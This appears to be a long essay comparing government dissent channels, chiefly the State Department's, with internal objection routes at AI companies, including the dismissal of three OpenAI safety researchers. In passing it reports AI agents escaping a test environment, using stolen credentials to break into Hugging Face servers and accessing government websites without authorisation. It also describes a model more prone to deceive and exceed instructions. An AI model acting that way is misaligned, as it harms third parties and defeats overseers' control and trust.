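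An employee who objects to a decision the rules allow is in a weaker position. When Anthropic revised its framework in 2026, it said it could pause development even where the framework did not require it. An employee who wants the company to pause can therefore report its refusal as a breach only if the framework requires a pause. The company can also change the framework, and an employee who thinks the change is a mistake has no breach to report.

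In its policy, OpenAI asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether leaders made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, it tells them, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong." That is reasonable up to a point, since a company with thousands of employees cannot let each of them veto a release. But careful people can hold a thorough debate and still make a terrible decision. The review that follows an escalation has the same limitation, because Compliance mainly checks whether the right people had enough information.

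SB 53's protection for reports of danger covers some lawful decisions. A covered employee with test results showing that a model gives substantial help to someone making a biological weapon could report them even if the company had followed all its own rules. Someone who believes that releasing the model will push rival companies to be less careful would find it much harder to show a "specific" danger. This second objection is closer to what diplomats usually write in dissent cables, and whistleblower law barely covers it.

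Employees have raised that sort of worry publicly instead. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow that research. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and one of Anthropic's founders, Jared Kaplan, so the statement was not a protest against management. The signers also asked nothing of the companies themselves, which made signing much safer than demanding the cancellation of a particular model.

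### The routes side by side

| Question | Dissent Channel | NRC and NASA procedures | OpenAI | Anthropic (breaches of its framework) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it? | US citizens on the State Department's regular staff | NRC staff; staff on NASA's programmes and projects | Employees, interns, contractors and other workers | Employees, board members and apparently outside research partners | Google's staff, under its general code of conduct |
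| Who must answer, and by when? | The Policy Planning Staff, normally in 30 to 60 working days | A senior manager after a panel reports (NRC); the next level of management (NASA) | Compliance; no deadline of its own for safety concerns | The Responsible Scaling Officer by default | No published procedure for disputes over a model |
| What record does it leave? | The message, later kept in classified files | The objection and decision (NRC); a joint statement of facts and positions (NASA) | Compliance's internal records | A report on an outside firm's platform | Internal records |
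| Who outside can see it? | Nobody as a matter of course | The public, if the objector asks and the agency clears it (NRC); nobody as a matter of course (NASA) | Nobody as a matter of course | Nobody as a matter of course | Nobody as a matter of course |
| Can it stop the action? | No | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| What protects the user? | The department's own rules | The agencies' own rules | Company policy; SB 53 for covered employees | Company policy; SB 53 for covered employees | Google's code; SB 53 for covered employees; British law in London |

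SB 53's monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors apply to all three companies, but only for the disclosures it covers.

OpenAI and Anthropic offer more anonymity than the State Department, since their staff can raise a concern without giving a name. But to stay anonymous, someone in a small team may have to leave out details that others would need to check the report.

The State Department gives dissenters a better reply than OpenAI does. It owes them a substantive answer, while OpenAI promises only to tell people who escalate a safety concern that the review has ended. The NRC does much better than both because of its review panels. OpenAI or Anthropic could set up similar panels fairly easily. Both employ plenty of people who could check a colleague's test results, and a panel could include an outsider who had agreed to keep the company's secrets.

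### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dismissals followed a serious accident that OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

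OpenAI said that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company did not disclose the specific violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, and said they "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports.

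The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side in a public letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. Compliance can send an employee's safety concern to two of these bodies. The researchers wrote the letter after they lost their jobs, and published it at the same time as they sent it.

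The three cases differed. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented, OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during it, and Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood at the time.

Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers can read it for signs of deception or other problems, but some new designs could make this harder. He shared material with outsiders for this work. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details first, checked with his managers, and understood that senior people supported him. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting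 safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department did not act. When she later opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

The researchers also denied giving The Information the material for its 1 September article about OpenAI's Astra model, and said the article had damaged their own work. They had also heard a rumour about a shared board memo, and said nobody at OpenAI had ever asked them about it.

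The two accounts differ mainly over what the researchers were allowed to do. Korbak and Balesni acknowledge communicating with outsiders, and Wang acknowledges opening the email. OpenAI calls the relevant policies clear, while the researchers say those for the METR investigation were still changing. Publishing the rules that applied to METR, with any secrets removed, would help outsiders decide who is right about Korbak. It would not settle the other two cases, and OpenAI may have had a good reason to dismiss one of the three and not the others.

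Both sides also have reasons to give an incomplete account. The researchers are defending their reputations. OpenAI may want to protect confidential information or avoid a lawsuit, but its silence on details makes its account impossible to check. The researchers have at least made specific claims that OpenAI could contradict, but so far the company has answered mainly with general statements about trust.

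None of the three says they were punished for a report to Compliance or the Integrity Line, so the dismissals do not directly test the company's escalation route, but they do expose a gap in it. OpenAI promises to protect staff who report concerns to outside authorities, by which it means government bodies, and METR is a private nonprofit. SB 53 does not list private evaluators either. A researcher who tells METR something alarming is therefore relying on OpenAI's permission to talk to it, and OpenAI treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

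Seven months after the Blood telegram, the State Department told its diplomats to keep dissent in-house, and the researchers fear a similar restriction at OpenAI. They wrote that the company might use their dismissal to end its work with METR or limit what evaluators can see, although Sam Altman, its chief executive, had promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators lasting access like employees have. They asked OpenAI to keep that promise and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The second request would be sensible even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, because their former colleagues still have to talk to evaluators and need to know what could get them fired.

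### Has an objection ever held back a model?

The best documented case came in the same week as the dismissals. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it was holding back its GPT-6.1 Astra model because of concerns that NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes as "voiced by its researchers". Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

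Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes the decision as cancelling a release planned for October, while NPR calls it a delay. He adds that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

Researchers' concerns evidently mattered here, but there is no evidence that anyone used the Integrity Line or went over a manager's head. Jain, who was in charge of the relevant work, publicly defended the decision. The case is therefore closer to a State Department office refusing to clear a proposal than to a dissent cable. The researchers also had test results, which are harder to dismiss than a general worry about the pace of development.

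OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. It is impossible to tell whether the same test results would have stopped a release if the company had been under less pressure.

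OpenAI had gone ahead with launching GPT-4o in 2024. The Washington Post reported that some of its safety staff felt pressed to rush their tests, which took about a week, to keep the launch on schedule. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The public did not learn of a formal objection, or of the company's answer to one, in either case. Companies also have good reason to announce a change of mind but would rather keep quiet about overruling their researchers, so the public record probably makes them look more responsive than they are.

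Jackson credits OpenAI for the Astra decision but argues that a private company should not be making it. If regulators had the power to stop a release, a researcher could take test results to someone who did not depend on the company's success. Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a catastrophic danger to California's attorney general, but the act does not require the company to get the state's approval before releasing a model.

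### How working for a company changes the problem

Congress can subpoena a private company, but no committee oversees OpenAI as the House Foreign Affairs Committee oversees the State Department. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to companies, so an objection inside one may never become public, even decades later. Employees who want legislators to hear their concerns usually have to approach legislators themselves or attract their attention. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon, who had spent three years working on model training at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and posted a letter explaining why. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the letter received more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with opposing views on AI to support the same safety bill. That is an impressive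 response to one letter, though three senators' support is far from enough to pass a bill.

Confidentiality agreements restrict AI researchers much as classification restricts diplomats, but they also protect a company's commercial secrets, which are hard to separate from information about safety. To explain why a model has become difficult to monitor, a researcher may need to describe how it works, which competitors would like to know. An employer can then treat the warning as a leak of valuable technology, whatever the researcher's motive. Leaks can alarm a company's customers and investors, but they put less formal pressure on it than on a Secretary of State, who has to answer questions from Congress.

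Many AI researchers also own shares in their employer, which gives them a reason to avoid raising a public alarm that could make the shares worth less, even if nobody threatens to take the shares away. But someone who has already sold a large stake can afford to resign more easily than Brady Kiesling could in 2003. A junior employee whose shares are unsold or not yet fully earned has much more to lose, and a contractor may own none.

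Companies also make some of these decisions quickly. Reporters were writing about one version of Astra in early September, and OpenAI had planned to release the next in October. Under SB 53, a report filed just after the directors' quarterly update might not reach them for almost three months. By then the company could have released the model the employee was worried about and begun work on its successor.

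## What the cases show: changed policy or absorbed objections

Thirty-five dissents that diplomats sent through the Dissent Channel between 1972 and 2025 can be compared because some record exists of both the request and the outcome. One of the less familiar dates from January 2021, after a mob attacked the Capitol. Unredacted's *2021 Documents in Review* (2021) quotes diplomats asking the State Department to "explicitly denounce President Trump's role" and to mention Trump by name in its public statements. They wanted to show other countries that "not even the president" was above the law. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo had condemned the violence without blaming Trump, and he left office that month without doing what they asked.

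The results fall into four groups. A policy "changed" if officials did the main thing the dissenter asked for, and was "adjusted" if they granted part of the request or used some of the dissenter's ideas. Both labels also require somebody who knew the case to connect the officials' decision to the dissent. "Later influence claimed" means somebody credits the dissent with affecting a later decision. Every other dissent had "no visible effect", even if policy moved the dissenter's way for other reasons. These labels slightly understate the success of Arthur Purcell and Tex Harris, who mainly wanted to get their reports from Australia and Argentina to Washington, and did.

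The table also includes two well-known protests sent outside the channel, the Blood telegram and the Bosnia letter of 1993, but the success rates below leave them out.

| Subject | Signers | Against a policy the President was committed to? | Leak | Reply | Reprisal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Pakistan, 1971 (before the channel) | 20 | Yes | Wide circulation inside government | Defence of the policy within a day | Blood's recall | No visible effect |
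| Burundi, 1972 | 1 | Unclear | None known | Detailed, in 13 days | None known | No visible effect |
| My Lai, 1972 | 1 | Unclear | None known | Acknowledgement only | None known; author retiring | No visible effect |
| Bombing of North Vietnam; Camp David (two cases) | 1 each | Yes | None known | Unknown | None known | No visible effect |
| Improper requests from members of Congress, 1974 | 1 | No | None known | Guidance was "adequate" | None known | No visible effect |
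| Cyprus, 1974 | 1 | Unclear; Kissinger was | Subpoena | Acknowledgement after five months | Loss of post | No visible effect |
| Sudan, 1975 | 1 | Unclear | None known | Evasive | None known | No visible effect |
| Reporting from Australia and Argentina, late 1970s (two cases) | 1 each | No | None known | Unknown | Bad evaluations | No visible effect |
| Relations with Vietnam, 1977 | 1 | No | None known | Friendly | None known | No visible effect |
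| Secrecy labels, 1977 | 1 | No | None known | Partial concession | None known | No visible effect |
| Zaire; the Persian Gulf; West Germany (three cases) | 1 each | Unclear | None known | Unknown | None known | No visible effect |
| Chile, 1979 | 4 | No | None known | Same-day acknowledgement | None known | No visible effect |
| Cambodia's UN seat, Carter years | A small group | No | None known | Vance agreed, then reverted | None known | No visible effect |
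| Bill to bar aid, probably to Vietnam | 1 | No | None known | Unknown | None known | No visible effect |
| Road signs in Panama | 1 | No | None known | Unknown | None known | Changed |
| Warning of martial law in Poland | 1 | No | None known | None | None known | No visible effect |
| Sanctions on Poland, 1983 | 1 | Yes | None known | Inadequate, in the Open Forum chair's view | None known | No visible effect |
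| UN spending, 1984 | 1 | No | None known | Compromise after high-level review | None known | Adjusted |
| Bosnia, 1992 | 3 | Yes | None known | Unknown | None known | Later influence claimed |
| Bosnia, 1993 (outside the channel) | 12 or 13 | Under review | Yes | Meeting with Christopher | Loss of access | Later influence claimed |
| Visa for Gerry Adams, 1994 | Unknown | Yes | None known | Unknown | None known | No visible effect |
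| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 (two cases) | 1 each | Yes | None known | Talking points, in one case | None known | No visible effect |
| Running occupied Iraq, 2004 | 1 | No | Publicity from an award | Unknown | None known | Later influence claimed |
| Syria, 2016 | 51 | Yes | Yes | Meeting with Kerry; text unpublished | None known | No visible effect |
| First travel ban, 2017 | About 1,000 | Yes | Yes | None public | One suspected | No visible effect |
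| Travel ban, from Dubai, 2017 | 1 | Yes | Yes | None public | None known | No visible effect |
| Visa screening, 2017 | 1 | No | None known | Answered most points | None known | Adjusted |
| Capitol riot, 2021 | Unknown | Yes | Yes | None public | None known | No visible effect |
| Kabul, 2021 | 23 | Yes | Yes, after the city fell | Within a week | None known | No visible effect |
| Gaza, 2023 (two cases) | 100 on one | Yes | Yes | Letter to all staff | None known | No visible effect |
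| USAID, 2025 | More than 700 | Yes | Yes | None public | None known | No visible effect |

Officials changed a policy in one of the 35 cases and adjusted it in two, a success rate of 9 percent. Adding the two cases of claimed later influence raises the rate to 14 percent. Also counting the six dissents whose authors got some of what they wanted, on Vietnam in 1977, Chile, Syria, Kabul and (twice) the travel ban, raises it to 31 percent, but this is generous because other pressures better explain those outcomes. The success rate therefore depends heavily on how readily one credits a dissent with what happened after it.

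None of these figures is a good estimate for dissents in general. Three successes in a random sample of 35 would fit a true rate anywhere between about 2 and 23 percent, and this sample isn't random. Fourteen of the cases come from Bird's interviews, and most of the recent ones come from leaks. Only five date from 1985 to 2015, when diplomats probably sent around 250 messages. The cases can show that something has happened at least once, such as a lone officer getting a rule relaxed or losing a job, but they are very weak evidence of how often it happens.

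### What seems to make a difference

Fifteen of the dissents challenged a policy to which the President was committed, and officials did not change or adjust the policy in response to any of them. All three successes are among the 13 dissents that did not challenge the President. (The other seven are unclear.) If the three successes had fallen at random among those 28 cases, all three would have been among the 13 about 9 percent of the time. This is suggestive but fairly weak evidence, and it is also easier to call a President "committed" after he has refused to change the policy.

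The obvious explanation for the pattern is that a Secretary of State can settle a dispute between two bureaus but cannot end the President's war.

The evidence that dissent changed policy is stronger for small requests than for important questions that were still undecided. Putting up road signs and letting one ambassador make exceptions to a budget rule were both small requests. The dissents on Chile and on Cambodia's UN seat reached officials who had not yet made a final decision. They considered both dissents seriously, but nobody has shown that either affected the outcome.

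All three successes came from individuals, and all five dissents with more than 20 signers failed. But those five all challenged a President, which explains their failure at least as well as the number of signers does. Six officers who challenged a President on their own, over North Vietnam, Camp David, Poland, Iraq and the travel ban, also failed. People don't collect hundreds of signatures for a minor request, so there is no example of a large group making one.

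A senior ally seems to matter more than extra signers, at least in disputes inside the department. Both dissents that led to an adjustment had senior support. Elliott Abrams backed the one on UN spending, and the leaders of Elzar Camper's own bureau backed the one on visa screening. The dissent on Cambodia's UN seat also won over Cyrus Vance, though only briefly. Even the Secretary of State's agreement wasn't enough for the Syria signers, who lost because Obama did not agree.

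The clearest reprisals against the channel's users fell on people who had dissented alone. Bird mentions at least two further cases of interference with the channel that came before the Foreign Service Grievance Board in 1979 and 1980. No reprisal has been proven against a signer of one of the large dissents, though a missed promotion is hard to trace to dissent. But Gurman writes in The Nation that many of the channel's users rose to senior positions.

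### The historians and the Congressional Research Service

Berndt and Holzer ask whether dissent messages have an impact and answer, "In short, yes." The Congressional Research Service found that they "may rarely impact foreign policy". These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different standards. Berndt and Holzer say a message has an impact if it adds a view to a continuing discussion, prompts a review, brings another office into the debate or delays a decision's implementation. The Research Service looked for a shift in the administration's policy. The cable about Cambodia's UN seat would meet Berndt and Holzer's standard, because Vance reconsidered, but not the Research Service's, because he returned to his original decision.

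The Research Service relied on a handful of famous messages, most of them about wars that diplomats had little chance of influencing by any method. Berndt and Holzer had far better access to the files, but they name no message that changed a policy. Classification could explain this for recent dissents, but not for the early ones, which anyone can now read. Berndt and Holzer praise several of these early dissents as thoughtful or prescient, but that doesn't show they had any influence.

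Dissent that enriches a discussion without changing the policy still has some value, because officials who hear an objection may prepare better for the consequences even if they go ahead. But that would be little comfort to a diplomat who wrote to stop a massacre.

### How to test a claim of delayed influence

Berndt and Holzer also argue that some dissents that failed at the time "influenced" how leaders thought about the same problem in later years. Holzer mentions a related idea from the psychologist Todd Kashdan, the "sleeper effect," in which people may reject dissent at first and come to appreciate it later. This is plausible, since someone who ignored a warning and then saw it come true may well listen more carefully the next time.

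It is hard to tell whether dissent changed a policy, because almost every policy changes eventually. Someone could credit the 1978 cable on Zaire with anything Washington did about Mobutu over the next 19 years. Dissenters are also rarely the only people making their argument, as the debate over Bosnia showed.

Good evidence that dissent changed policy would be a later policy paper that adopted a dissenter's specific proposal, preferably one that nobody else was making. A diary entry or memo in which an official mentioned the dissent before making the new decision would also help. Memoirs and testimony, such as Antony Blinken's about the Kabul cable, are weaker evidence because people like to remember themselves as having listened.

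The Chile memo of October 1979 would be a good case to try this on. The four officials made precise proposals, and the Carter administration took some of the same steps within two months. A historian could compare the memo with the options Carter's advisers discussed that November, and check whether the same measures already appeared in earlier papers. The historian would also need to look at similar disputes in which nobody used the channel, to avoid mistaking the normal evolution of a policy for the effect of a dissent.

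### Thomson and the domesticated dissenter

Failed dissent may also make a bad policy easier to continue. James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, made this argument in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), three years before the State Department recognised a right to dissent. He wanted to explain how able and decent people had produced such a disastrous war, and part of his answer was "the domestication of dissenters".

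Thomson thought that the doubters wanted to stay in the government, while their colleagues wanted to feel that they had given the opposing view a full hearing. Giving the doubters a recognised role satisfied both. Thomson's superior at the White House called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admits that this gave him a sense of dignity and acceptance. President Johnson reportedly greeted his aide Bill Moyers as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". The escalation continued even though the doubters had voiced their objections.

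Thomson also described an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials kept quiet about one decision to have more influence over a later one, and could go on doing so indefinitely. Those who stayed sometimes ended up helping to sell the war, because doubters were good at calming other doubters. One of Thomson's senior colleagues spent three quarters of his working days on public relations about Vietnam. Thomson himself had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and fought unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

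In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman drew on Thomson's essay and noted that a recognised role makes dissenters predictable. If everyone knows that one official will oppose the bombing, they can discount the objection before they hear it. By accepting that role as a member of the team, the official also gives up the threat to resign.

The Dissent Channel can look like the same arrangement with written records. The Open Forum's reformers said much the same in 1984. Thomas Boyatt, quoted in The Nation, thought the channel "helps to defuse the inevitable tensions policy disagreements generate", apparently as praise. Holzer advises dissenters to anticipate counterarguments, find allies and demonstrate their loyalty to the group. This is sensible advice for getting a hearing, but Thomson's doubters were also loyal, so loyalty may not be enough to change policy.

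However, officials in Washington may never meet a diplomat who sends one cable, so they have little chance to grow fond of the diplomat or learn to tune out the objections, as they might with an adviser who attends every meeting as the house dove. A cable is more likely to absorb an objection by letting officials consider it dealt with once the Policy Planning Staff has replied.

If the channel mainly absorbed objections, most dissenters would stay and keep quiet after using it. But Ann Wright resigned over Iraq before her reply arrived. The large dissents over Syria, the travel ban, Gaza and USAID were in the newspapers within days or weeks, so the channel has been bad at containing mass protests. It may be much better at containing individuals. That is hard to confirm, because an officer who sent a cable in 1995, received a polite answer and went back to work would look the same as one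 whom the answer had persuaded.

### Was George Ball absorbed?

Thomson's main example was George Ball, the Under Secretary of State. Berndt and Holzer call Ball's opposition to the war "the worst-kept secret in the State Department". Thomson writes that once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and let him speak from time to time as the war escalated. Time's *Pentagon Papers* describes him as "warning respectfully" that the others were on the wrong course. On 1 July 1965 Ball sent Johnson a memo urging a compromise settlement. Four weeks later Johnson announced that American forces in Vietnam would grow from 75,000 to 125,000. There were more than 300,000 when Ball left in the autumn of 1966.

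Ball's failure to stop the war fits Thomson's argument, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Ball lost the policy debate. Vietnam was Johnson's central foreign policy, and later dissents against similarly central policies failed even though no one had turned their authors into tolerated in-house critics. To prove that the administration absorbed Ball's dissent, Thomson would have to show that Ball's presence made it easier for the others to escalate. He offers a useful insider's impression, but he only assumes that Ball "felt good" after speaking. He also concedes that matters might have "gotten worse faster" if Ball had kept silent or left earlier.

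Ball rejected the description. In his 1982 memoirs, he wrote that Johnson called him a "devil's advocate" so that outsiders who heard about his opposition would not conclude that the administration was divided. He was irritated by writers who later treated his long effort to get the United States out of Vietnam as a kind of exercise. If Ball was right, Johnson knew that Ball meant what he said, but colleagues who heard the label could still have taken him less seriously.

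### Nemeth's experiments on sincere dissent

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether a dissenter's sincerity matters. In an early experiment, she compared people who sincerely held a minority view with people playing devil's advocate. The devil's advocate mostly led others to think of more reasons for what they already believed. But the others did not know what the devil's advocate really thought, so the study left open whether knowing would have made a difference.

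Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate. One was known to agree with the assigned position, one was known to disagree with it, and the third did not reveal their real opinion. This time the researchers measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people proposed. The sincere minority did better than all three devil's advocates.

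The closest comparison to Ball is the devil's advocate who agreed with the assigned position. That advocate believed the argument, but being assigned the role still seems to have made the dissent less useful. Calling a sincere opponent a devil's advocate could therefore reduce the benefit of having one.

The experiments also offer a reply to Thomson, because they suggest that dissenters can improve a group's thinking without persuading the group. Other research is more mixed. Klocke (2007) found that differences in initial preferences made members of small groups more inclined to exchange information that supported those preferences, but less biased in evaluating it. These groups made better decisions than groups that started out agreeing, but only when they had not also been trained to avoid bias.

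The groups in Nemeth's study were very different from the State Department. Their members had not spent years defending their first answer in public, and coming up with better solutions is not the same as adopting one. Their dissenter also took part in the discussion. Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, quotes Nemeth's example of the film *12 Angry Men*, in which Henry Fonda's character stops 11 other jurors from rushing to a guilty verdict. He can answer each objection as it comes up, and the jury cannot convict without him, whereas an official who writes a dissent cable is not there to answer objections and cannot block the decision.

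A dissent cable is likely to be sincere, since few people would risk their careers to argue for a view they don't hold. But the Policy Planning Staff writes the reply, and often has to defend a policy that the Secretary has no intention of changing. Writing that defence could lead the staff to think of more arguments for the existing policy, as listening to a devil's advocate did for participants in Nemeth's early experiment. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it is true, meeting with the dissenters would be better than writing to them, and having someone with no stake in the policy assess the dissent would be better still.

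### Katyal's case for more internal checks

Neal Katyal, a law professor at Georgetown University, defended internal dissent for a different reason. In *Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), he argued that the executive branch needs internal checks when Congress fails to provide external ones. He was writing about the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a shorter essay, *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), he complained that Congress had either passed open-ended laws that did not restrain the President or passed none at all.

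Katyal treated the Foreign Service as a model for the rest of the civil service, because its members have professional standards, protected careers and an approved way to disagree. He favoured extending dissent channels to other agencies, but he did not expect dissent alone to restrain a President. He also wanted agencies with overlapping responsibilities, so that one could challenge another, and impartial officials inside the government to settle their disputes.

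This combination partly answers the absorption argument. Officials can file away a lone diplomat's objection, but they would find it harder to ignore one that another department shared or that an independent official had to rule on. The 1984 dispute over UN spending worked a little like this, because two bureaus disagreed and neither could overrule the other.

The main objection to Katyal's scheme is that it could weaken democratic accountability. Elena Kagan, later a Supreme Court justice, had argued in 2001 that presidential control makes the bureaucracy more accountable to voters because they can see who is in charge. The scheme would be hard to defend if it let diplomats block an elected President's lawful policy, but a dissent channel only obliges officials to read an argument and answer it. This does not weaken voters' control and may spare the President a mistake.

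In practice, the executive can also weaken its own internal checks. The Trump administration's changes to promotions and grievances since 2025 have weakened the kinds of career protection Katyal hoped to copy elsewhere. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach want Congress to ensure that employees can dissent safely, including by taking their objections to Congress itself. A statute would be much harder for a Secretary to undo than a chapter of the department's manual. But to pass one, Congress would need the interest in restraining the executive that Katyal had found missing.

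## When a dissent channel is a good reason to stay

Diplomats who object to an order can carry it out, move to another post, dissent or resign. The Congressional Research Service found that they generally carry it out, because their job requires it. But they can also combine these options or try them in turn. Berndt and Holzer write that the State Department's history is full of dissenters who carried out policies they had fought, and others who found different work or resigned.

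The State Department tells applicants that staff "must publicly defend U.S. government policy, despite personal reservations". Those who cannot may consider "professional adjustments, including the option to resign".

It makes sense to leave resignation until last because it is the hardest step to reverse. Matt Waxman, who advised the Pentagon on the treatment of detainees in 2004 and 2005, told Alexandra Hall Hall, "You only get to resign once". Hall Hall, a British diplomat who had resigned in 2019, interviewed him and other conflicted officials for *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2021). Waxman exaggerated a little, since Anthony Lake resigned over Cambodia and later returned to run the Policy Planning Staff.

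People can also leave without protesting. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, thought the invasion of Iraq was unlawful. In March 2003 she was ready to resign, but she asked for early retirement instead.

### What the channel adds to staying

Most reasons to stay in a government job have nothing to do with a dissent channel. Christopher Datta, a retired diplomat, opposed the Iraq war but remained in the Foreign Service. "I stayed and I found ways to serve," he wrote in *Foreign Service Resignations* (2019), a reason he could have given even if the Dissent Channel had never existed.

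An official deciding whether to stay should weigh their other useful work against how much they would add to the harm done by the policy they oppose. They should compare themselves with the person likely to replace them. Marshall Harris, for example, stayed on the Bosnia desk for a while in 1993 because he thought a successor would write weaker papers. Officials should also consider how much good they could do in another job.

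The channel adds one more term:

value of the channel = (extra chance of changing the decision × value of the change) − (chance of reprisal × cost of reprisal)

"Extra" excludes any chance that the policy would have changed anyway, and any effect the cable would have had if its author had sent it and resigned the next morning. Someone who has resigned cannot answer questions at a meeting with the Secretary, but they also cannot be given a bad evaluation by a supervisor.

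The numbers below are invented. One point equals the good an official does in a year of ordinary work. The first official is a consular officer who objects to a paperwork rule that keeps out some foreign students. The second is a political officer at an embassy who has to defend a war that the President has made a central policy.

| | Paperwork rule | President's war |
|---|---|---|
| Value of changing the decision | 2 | 1,000 |
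| Extra chance of changing it through the channel | 10% | 0.01% |
| Expected gain | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Expected cost of reprisal | 2% × 3 = 0.06 | 10% × 3 = 0.3 |
| **Value of the channel** | **+0.14** | **−0.2** |
| Other useful work in the next year | 1 | 1 |
| Harm added, compared with a successor | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Good the official could do elsewhere | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Staying minus leaving, without a cable** | **+0.35** | **−0.1** |
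| **Staying minus leaving, with a cable** | **+0.49** | **−0.3** |

The channel does not change either official's decision. The consular officer should stay with or without it and might as well send the cable, while the political officer should leave either way. Even if using the channel would do more harm than good, that is not itself a reason to resign, because nobody has to use it.

The second column depends heavily on the cable's chance of ending the war, which nobody knows. If that chance were 1 in 2,500 instead of 1 in 10,000, the political officer would do equally well by staying or leaving, and if it were any higher, staying would be better. The 15 dissents against policies to which a President was committed all failed, but that would be unsurprising whether the chance of success was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

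Even when thousands of lives are at stake, a tiny chance of changing the policy doesn't necessarily justify staying, because high stakes also increase the harm that the official may be adding to. In the example, the political officer adds one two-thousandth of the war's harm and has one chance in ten thousand of ending it. If the war were ten times as destructive, the harm the officer adds and the harm they could expect to prevent would both grow tenfold, and the case for leaving would be stronger. For a very harmful policy, the comparison depends mainly on whether the official's chance of stopping it is larger than their share of the harm.

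ADST's *Ambassador Jonathan Addleton* (2026), an oral history, describes a real case resembling the first column. In 2012 Addleton was the senior American civilian in southern Afghanistan. After the Pakistani Taliban shot the schoolgirl Malala Yousafzai, he wrote an article for the local press comparing her with an Afghan heroine of the same name who died in battle in 1880. Someone in the department's public affairs offices blocked it with the comment "Please no more Malala". Addleton sent a dissent cable about the article and about how slowly the department responded to events.

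Addleton had volunteered for a year in Kandahar and spent much of it meeting tribal leaders, so he had plenty of reasons to be there. A reply within the normal deadline would also have come too late for the article, because The New York Times ran a similar piece within weeks. But the reply could still have helped the next person who needed something approved quickly.

### Whether leaders believe the threat to leave

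Albert Hirschman argued in his 1970 book that complaints have more influence when the people making them could also leave. A shop has a reason to listen to customers who might go elsewhere. A Secretary of State who knows that a dissenter will keep working whatever the answer risks little by refusing.

Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats this as a bargaining problem. Leaders can keep members from leaving by choosing a policy those members can accept, and voice gives members a share of what both sides gain by avoiding an exit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the department would lose 5 points if an experienced officer left and 2 points if it made a concession. The department is better off conceding. If the officer would stay regardless, it gains nothing by conceding. If it would lose 500 points by conceding, as it might by ending a President's war, it will let the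 officer go.

Leaders can most easily give way on minor issues, but few people would believe a threat to resign over a paperwork rule. The threat is probably most useful in disputes that matter a great deal to the official and much less to the President. The 1979 argument over Chile may have been such a dispute, though none of the four dissenters is known to have threatened to leave.

A group resignation could hurt a government more than a single departure. Miles Taylor, chief of staff at the Department of Homeland Security in Donald Trump's first term, told Hall Hall that he spent six months trying to organise a joint resignation of senior officials, including the defence secretary, Jim Mattis. He thought his own departure would have no impact. By his account, the others "all chickened out", and Trump removed people he recognised as objectors. Each official would have faced the full consequences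 of resigning while depending on the others for the resignation to have an effect.

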